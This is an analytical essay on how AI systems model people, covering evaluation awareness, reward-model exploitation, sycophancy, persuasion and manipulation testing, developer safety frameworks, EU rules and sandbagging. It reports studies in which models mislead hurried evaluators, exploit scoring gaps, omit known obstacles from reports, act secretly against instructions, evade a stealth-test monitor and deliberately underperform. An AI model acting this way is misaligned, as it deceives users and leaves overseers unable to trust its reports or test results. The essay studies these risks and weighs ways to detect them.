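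The dispute also clarifies the third premise. In the one setting that the critics repaired, answering correctly became an easier way to get a high reward once the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by giving evaluators the evidence they need to judge the work. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll do not dispute the general incentive to mislead, and say that it has already affected products trained on users' feedback. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for being too agreeable fits that description.

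### Human judges and automatic scorers

Wen and colleagues trained their models on scores from a reward model or a pair of simple tests, not from people. What the models learned from these scores carried over to people they had never encountered.

Modelling an automatic scorer is a different skill from modelling a person. A system needs to know about the tests to predict whether a program will pass them, whereas predicting whether a treasurer will approve a budget requires knowing what she believes, what she worries about and how much time she has. Developers can also inspect and repair an automatic scorer, then run it again on the same answers. As Wen and colleagues point out, exploiting only the scorer does less harm, because people who see that an answer is bad can still reject it.

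A system that learns to exploit a reward model's biases also learns something about people, because the reward model is trained on human ratings and picks up some of the raters' biases. Researchers at Anthropic describe this kind of exploitation as a known problem that contributes to sycophancy.

Some recent systems pay attention to how they are scored. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that a group of OpenAI agents that attacked another company during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored. Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though this seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic found significant rates of such reasoning in a later model, Mythos 5, and noted that the model didn't always put it into words.

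Models differ widely in how often they act on such knowledge. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by the company Gray Swan of how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Evidently, a model can be highly capable and still rarely exploit such gaps.

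A low rate of this kind is weak evidence that a system is honest with a human checker. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. A system that never tampered with the error checks in the treasurer's spreadsheet would still serve her badly if it didn't report that it couldn't find last year's accounts.

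### Recognising a test

Gray Swan's low rates could also partly reflect evaluation awareness, which is a system's recognition that it is being tested. This is relevant to human modelling because a system that recognises a test can then guess what the tester wants to see. If it behaves differently as a result, the tester doesn't learn how it behaves in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell which were from tests. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

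These scores show what models can detect when asked, which is probably more than they detect unprompted. A model could also conceal what it has detected, and nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly. The rankings could also change if a benchmark included many conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5, which all the models in one comparison judged the most like real use.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what the model has recognised. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the activations of six open-weight models to separate test questions from ordinary requests. At the best layer of each model, the AUROC was above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to questions from an honesty test contained no sign that the model suspected a test, and the activations hardly predicted which answers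 did contain such a sign. Part of the separation may come from differences in wording between test questions and ordinary requests, as with the probes for users' traits.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The measure counts only transcripts in which the model's internal activity seemed to link the awareness to a choice it made. But Anthropic said little or nothing about how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes a large increase in Google's new model too, with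 conflicting evidence about its effects.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from people's use of OpenAI's programming tool. References to a test appeared in the models' reasoning in 57 to 84 percent of the test attempts and 5 to 24 percent of the real ones. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the usual fear is that models behave better when they think someone is testing them.

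The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have affected their success more than whether they recognized that they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, but in 22.8 percent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because a genuine warning then looked like a trick.

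If the guesses caused this difference, a model that always guessed correctly would raise the overall success rate from 46.1 to about 61 percent. It would score higher because it modeled the evaluator better, while its behavior in real use stayed the same. But the guesses were not randomly assigned, and some situations may both make a wrong guess more likely and be harder to handle. The test situations also matched the real ones only approximately.

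Changing a model's internal representations gives better evidence of cause. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment in which suppressing representations of evaluation awareness made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do so in real use too.

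Counting how often models voice suspicion of a test can't settle whether that suspicion changes how they act. In one simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the model that most often acted secretly against its instructions also voiced suspicion most often. But it acted secretly only slightly more often in the runs where it voiced suspicion, and there were too few runs to draw a firm conclusion.

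Evaluation awareness also makes improvements harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that it mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. The improvement may be real, but it would be more convincing if it also appeared in conversations that the model treated as ordinary use.

### What honest systems need to know about people

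A system that knows less about people can serve them worse. Suppose a draft budget is correct, but the treasurer will misread "net revenue" as the amount before costs. A system that foresees this can add a line of explanation, while one that doesn't will leave her with a false belief even though everything it told her was true.

The direct translator also needs a model of people. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. To answer honestly, the reporter has to convert the first description into the second, which requires knowing the categories people use. The direct translator uses this knowledge to put the facts into words, whereas the human simulator uses its knowledge of people to choose which facts to report.

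A system also needs to predict people to find out what they value. The widower may ask for the cheapest tariff when he wants one that will never surprise him with a large bill. A system that took him literally would make him unhappy. The OpenAI study supports this, since its models did worst when they misunderstood what the evaluator wanted.

The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the argument for them. Participants in Gong and colleagues' study did not significantly prefer models with improved theory of mind, although the improvements were small. The systems that infer the most about their users may also use that information to flatter them.

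Models of people could also strengthen oversight. In the example with 90 approved answers, 20 of which are wrong, suppose a second system predicts where hurried checkers are likely to make mistakes and sends 25 approved answers back for a longer look. If 15 of those are wrong and the checkers now catch 12, then 70 of the remaining 78 approved answers are right. That is about 90 percent, slightly better than before the first system learned to win undeserved approval.

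The second system would have to learn from cases where the truth later became known, because training it on the checkers' approval would teach it to miss the errors they miss. Wen and colleagues mention other ways language models could help evaluators, such as breaking a task into parts, criticising an answer or debating it. They noted in 2024 that most studies of such help had not tested it on errors that mislead people.

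### Whether to limit human modelling

Kumar and Garrabrant urged caution about human models partly because they weaken human approval as a check. A system that knows nothing about the treasurer will still make mistakes, but they won't tend to fall where she doesn't look. In the earlier arithmetic, limiting what the system knows about people might keep the number of wrong answers they approve at 10 instead of 20.

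How much such a limit reduces a system's usefulness depends on the task. A system that schedules the town's pumps can learn from flow meters and tank levels, and engineers can check its work by measuring the water pressure. Leaving novels out of its training data would barely affect its performance. A system that explains the charge to residents, or forecasts their reaction for the council, can't do its job without a model of them. Much of what people ask chatbots to do is closer to the second kind.

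Limiting what systems already trained on human writing know about people would mean removing knowledge that is mixed up with knowledge of language, history, law and much else. In the Opus 4.6 experiment, the model became slightly more likely to help with misuse when only its recognition of tests was suppressed. If that recognition is part of how the model detects bad intentions, removing knowledge of people could make a system less safe.

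Limiting what a system can learn about particular checks is more practical. The treasurer can choose which figures to trace only after she has the draft, and the council can keep her verdicts out of the system's training. This preserves some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted without making the system ignorant of people in general.

Keeping data about evaluators out of an AI system's training only partly protects them from being misled, because different people tend to miss similar things. Wen and colleagues' models misled evaluators whose judgements they had not been trained on. A system can also learn about a checker from her questions, and one that forecasts institutions well might anticipate what a review board will accept.

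Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal therefore makes most sense for systems like the pump scheduler, which can do without human models and whose results engineers can measure. For systems that have to understand people, adding checks that don't depend on what anybody finds convincing is more useful. If the council compares the budget with the money that arrives, it will discover that there was only one grant, even if the treasurer missed the mistake and the system had predicted that she would.

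## What developers and regulators test

Before releasing a system, a developer could test how well it can frighten a widower, predict how norms will shift or predict how a council will vote. Almost all the tests that developers publish are of the first kind, measuring how a conversation influences one person.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's safety framework is built around critical capability levels, abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm without safeguards. In September 2025, the company added one for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026)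 still calls the level exploratory. It also argues against costly security measures for models that reach it, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the first test against this level. Of 610 British participants, 421 talked to a chatbot and the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The chatbot had a list of manipulative tactics it could use and instructions to win people over to a given position. The researchers measured how much participants' opinions changed, and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

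On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed significantly more minds than the flashcards did but did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, even without instructions to persuade. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level or come near the lower "alert threshold", which is meant to give early warning.

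The comparison with the older model is weak evidence that manipulative ability had stopped growing. Even if 421 people talked to each model and about half of them changed their minds, the difference between the models would have had to be at least about ten percentage points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that, for both models, the largest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, compared with people who read flashcards instead of using AI. If 20 percent of flashcard readers changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 47 percent of those who talked to Gemini did. Google DeepMind again reports that the model stayed below the alert threshold, but readers can't check this because the card doesn't say what odds ratio would have crossed it. The essay *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* argues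 that a public safety document is accountable only if readers can follow the steps from task to result, threshold and safeguards.

Google DeepMind has relied on these results for smaller Gemini models. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the tests of Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card refers to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* announced stronger safeguards for Gemini 3.6 Flash against weapons and cyber misuse, but named none against manipulation.

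The threshold covers people misusing a model to manipulate others. A system that misled the town's treasurer on its own initiative would fall under a separate part of the framework, which covers stealth and a model's awareness of its situation. In one stealth test, a model plays a customer support agent that can work faster by breaking rules. Another system checks on it occasionally, and the model has to work out when it can break the rules without being caught. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges. These tests measure whether a model can anticipate a checking procedure, but not whether it can predict what a tired treasurer will overlook.

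### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI used to limit how persuasive a released model could be. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, it rated models from low to critical on persuasion and could not release a model still rated high after safeguards. In 2024, GPT-4o narrowly reached medium because its written arguments had beaten those of professional writers in three of twelve comparisons.

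In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would manage the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because its effects are usually gradual and hard to trace. But effects that are hard to trace are also a reason to measure persuasion before release, since investigators may never notice the damage afterwards.

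OpenAI still tests for some related harms. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance on its models to the standard safety tests for new releases.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has focused on weapons and AI research and has had no comparable threshold for persuasion. In 2024, Anthropic published an experiment in which arguments written by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as those written by people. Its recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, instead report how often a model flatters users, deceives them or encourages their delusions. Most of these results come from conversations in which another AI system plays the user, so they measure how often a model behaves this way, not how strongly its behavior affects people.

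xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. There are also outside tests of propensity. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of clearly harmful positions, while Gemini had got worse. In August 2025, even the most cautious of the models tested had made the attempt about a quarter of the time. A developer can evidently reduce such attempts a lot within months, although this doesn't make the model any less persuasive when somebody gets around its safeguards.

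### Tests in Shanghai and London

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes one of the largest persuasion tests run outside the AI companies. The researchers recruited 8,913 people to discuss topics such as nuclear energy and genetic engineering with AI systems. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, talked to a model that secretly tried to move them towards the opposite view, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers later repeated the experiment with another model, o4-mini, in place of the participants.

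The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model succeeded.

| Persuading model | People | Simulated people (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1 | 93.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4 | 85.6 |
| o4-mini | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2 | 61.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 89.5 |
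| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1 | 49.1 |

Shanghai AI Lab put most of the models in its "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The lab had not developed any of the models, so this classification had no direct effect on their release.

The percentages for people overstate the models' influence because the published design has no control group. Some people give a different rating the second time for no particular reason, and those who started at an extreme can only move in one direction. About 28 percent of participants moved away from the position Qwen 2.5 72B was promoting.

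Shanghai AI Lab notes that the simulated people were easier to persuade, but suggests that the overall pattern was similar enough for them to stand in for real people once the bias is corrected. The table gives limited support for this, since the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.5. GPT-4o came second with simulated people and second to last with real ones, so a developer who tested it only on o4-mini would have badly misjudged it relative to the others. This matters because a later edition of the report, from February 2026, tested newer models on persuading other language models.

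The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models, sometimes before release. It has a research programme on human influence, and its researchers worked on the large British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. These experiments compared ways of making a model more persuasive, which a single test before release doesn't do. But the institute doesn't license models, so a developer can release one however persuasive it is.

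### European rules

The European Union regulates manipulation by AI through Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain uses, and through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties to assess the most capable models.

Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

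If a lender's chatbot frightened the widower into a ruinous loan by falsely threatening a visit from bailiffs, the lender would probably break the first rule. It might also break the second if the chatbot exploited his poverty. Exploiting only his dread of debt would not break the second rule, because that dread is a personality trait and not one of the listed circumstances. If the false threat only made him pay a small bill a week early, the harm would probably be too slight for either rule to apply.

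The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 doesn't require any particular test before release, and regulators may find it hard to prove what caused someone's decision.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about testing and names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The means include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting.

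Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must assess all four risks in their most capable models, decide whether each risk is acceptable before release, and report to the EU's AI Office. METR (2025) offers a framework, based partly on the Code, in which a developer compares its results with predefined tiers of risk and then judges whether its safeguards are strong enough. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for the AI Office even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

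### What an open test of the Code measures

Companies' reports to the AI Office are largely confidential, so Emmerson and colleagues built a public alternative from existing benchmarks. It scores 18 models on the Code's four risks, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. When the researchers counted each model's worst response to each item, seven of nine developers scored lowest on harmful manipulation. Anthropic scored highest, at 59.8 out of 100, and Mistral lowest, at 26.7.

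None of the eleven benchmarks in this category measures whether a model changes anyone's mind. The closest, PersuSafety, tests whether a model agrees to persuade someone for an unethical purpose. DarkBench tests for flattery and attempts to keep users talking. Many of the others measure a model's own political leanings, such as how it rates autocratic leaders or whether it will endorse limits on human rights. These leanings may influence users, but a model that supports human rights could still be very good at deceiving people.

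One benchmark penalises a skill that accurate human modelling requires. The model answers questions about human rights twice, first in the role of a defender of individual liberty and then as a defender of state authority, and its score is lowered if the answers differ widely. A model that simulated both kinds of citizen accurately would tend to score badly.

Users can also make the score depend on a model's general ability:

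score = (safety score)^(1−w) × (100 − capability)^w

With a safety score of 60, a capability score of 50 and equal weights (w = 0.5), the result is about 55. Taking capability into account is reasonable because a more capable model can do more damage. But the capability score comes from a general index, so being good at mathematics can lower a model's score for manipulation.

Emmerson and colleagues had another model reword the test items or place them in invented scenarios, to make it harder for the tested models to rely on memorised items. A human judge checked 24 of the altered manipulation items and found that 16 still tested the same harm. For simple rewordings, the figure was 8 of 16. The researchers acknowledge that manipulation items are hard to rewrite without changing what they test, and say that their scores don't measure legal compliance.

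### Individuals, cultures and institutions

The Google DeepMind, Shanghai and British tests directly measure influence on individuals, but they do not measure what a system infers about its user or how much of its influence depends on modelling that person.

No developer appears to have set a release threshold for how well a model predicts cultural change or institutional decisions, although in 2023 Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing models' skill at political strategy. Outside organisations score models' forecasts of political events, but a high score doesn't trigger any safeguards.

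The Code mentions large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, which suggests its drafters had societies and institutions in mind. Testing individuals covers these only partly. Average effects on isolated participants don't show how one person's response can decide whether a practice spreads, as with the ten lawns. A chatbot that can persuade an online volunteer to sign a petition may not be able to persuade a minister, who has advisers and answers to a party. But persuading one minister may do more damage than persuading a thousand volunteers.

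Testing how well a model predicts people's decisions would be cheaper and safer than testing how well it influences them, because nobody has to be manipulated. A developer could ask a new model to forecast hundreds of council votes and compare its accuracy with its predecessor's. Deciding what score should delay a release would be much harder, since the same skill helps a charity plan a campaign and helps a lobbyist find the councillor most likely to give way.

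### Drawing out full ability without harming people

A threshold test is supposed to show the most a system can do, but a responsible researcher can't expose people to the full harm it could cause. Google DeepMind's participants gave consent, and an ethics committee that included outside academics approved the study. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company is still exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. A fraudster doesn't have these limits and can choose lonely targets, talk to them for months and pose as a relative.

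People who misuse a model may also work harder to improve it, for example by using a reward model to choose its replies, as in the British experiments. Someone who obtains a model's weights can remove its safety training. The Code therefore requires evaluators to match the effort of realistic attackers.

A test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can leave little or no margin of safety. Google DeepMind assumes that if a model is below the alert threshold, models developed before the next round of tests won't reach the critical level. Suppose the alert threshold is an effect of 10 percentage points and the critical level is 15. If the test brings out only 70 percent of a model's ability, a model capable of 14 points will score 9.8 and raise no alert, although it has almost reached the critical level. Righetti's argument that a model which fails a dangerous-capability test is probably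 safe therefore holds only if the test brought out most of the model's ability.

Researchers can reduce this problem without recruiting vulnerable people. They could promote harmless positions, vary the length of the conversations and extrapolate to longer ones, or use a version of the model without safety training. But extrapolating from healthy volunteers won't reveal a tactic that works only on desperate people. King also reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another, so a low score on public policy doesn't rule out a high one on personal debt.

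### Systems that hold back

A model may also sandbag, which Shanghai AI Lab defines as intentionally underperforming in a way that hides its true capabilities, often to avoid additional oversight. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could do this when asked, answering questions about dangerous subjects badly while performing normally on other tests. The study did not show that models do this unprompted. Evaluation awareness would make sandbagging easier, since a model has to identify when to underperform.

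In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested how well deliberate underperformance by AI models can be detected. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored these models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

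This remedy would be harder to use for persuasion. A mathematics problem has a correct solution to train on, while the most persuasive reply to a particular person is unknown. The results are also noisy, so a slightly weak argument could be put down to chance. To avoid attention, a model would only have to be about as persuasive as its predecessor. Google DeepMind reported the same maximum odds ratio for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 3 Pro. Nothing suggests that either model underperformed on purpose, and Gemini 3 Pro's poor results on the stealth tests make deliberate underperformance less likely, but the persuasion test alone couldn't show whether the lack of improvement was real.

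Developers could train a copy of the model on its most successful conversations and test it again. If the copy's persuasiveness improved much more than earlier models' did after the same training, either the first test had understated the model's ability or the new model was quicker to learn. Either would be a reason to distrust the original score.
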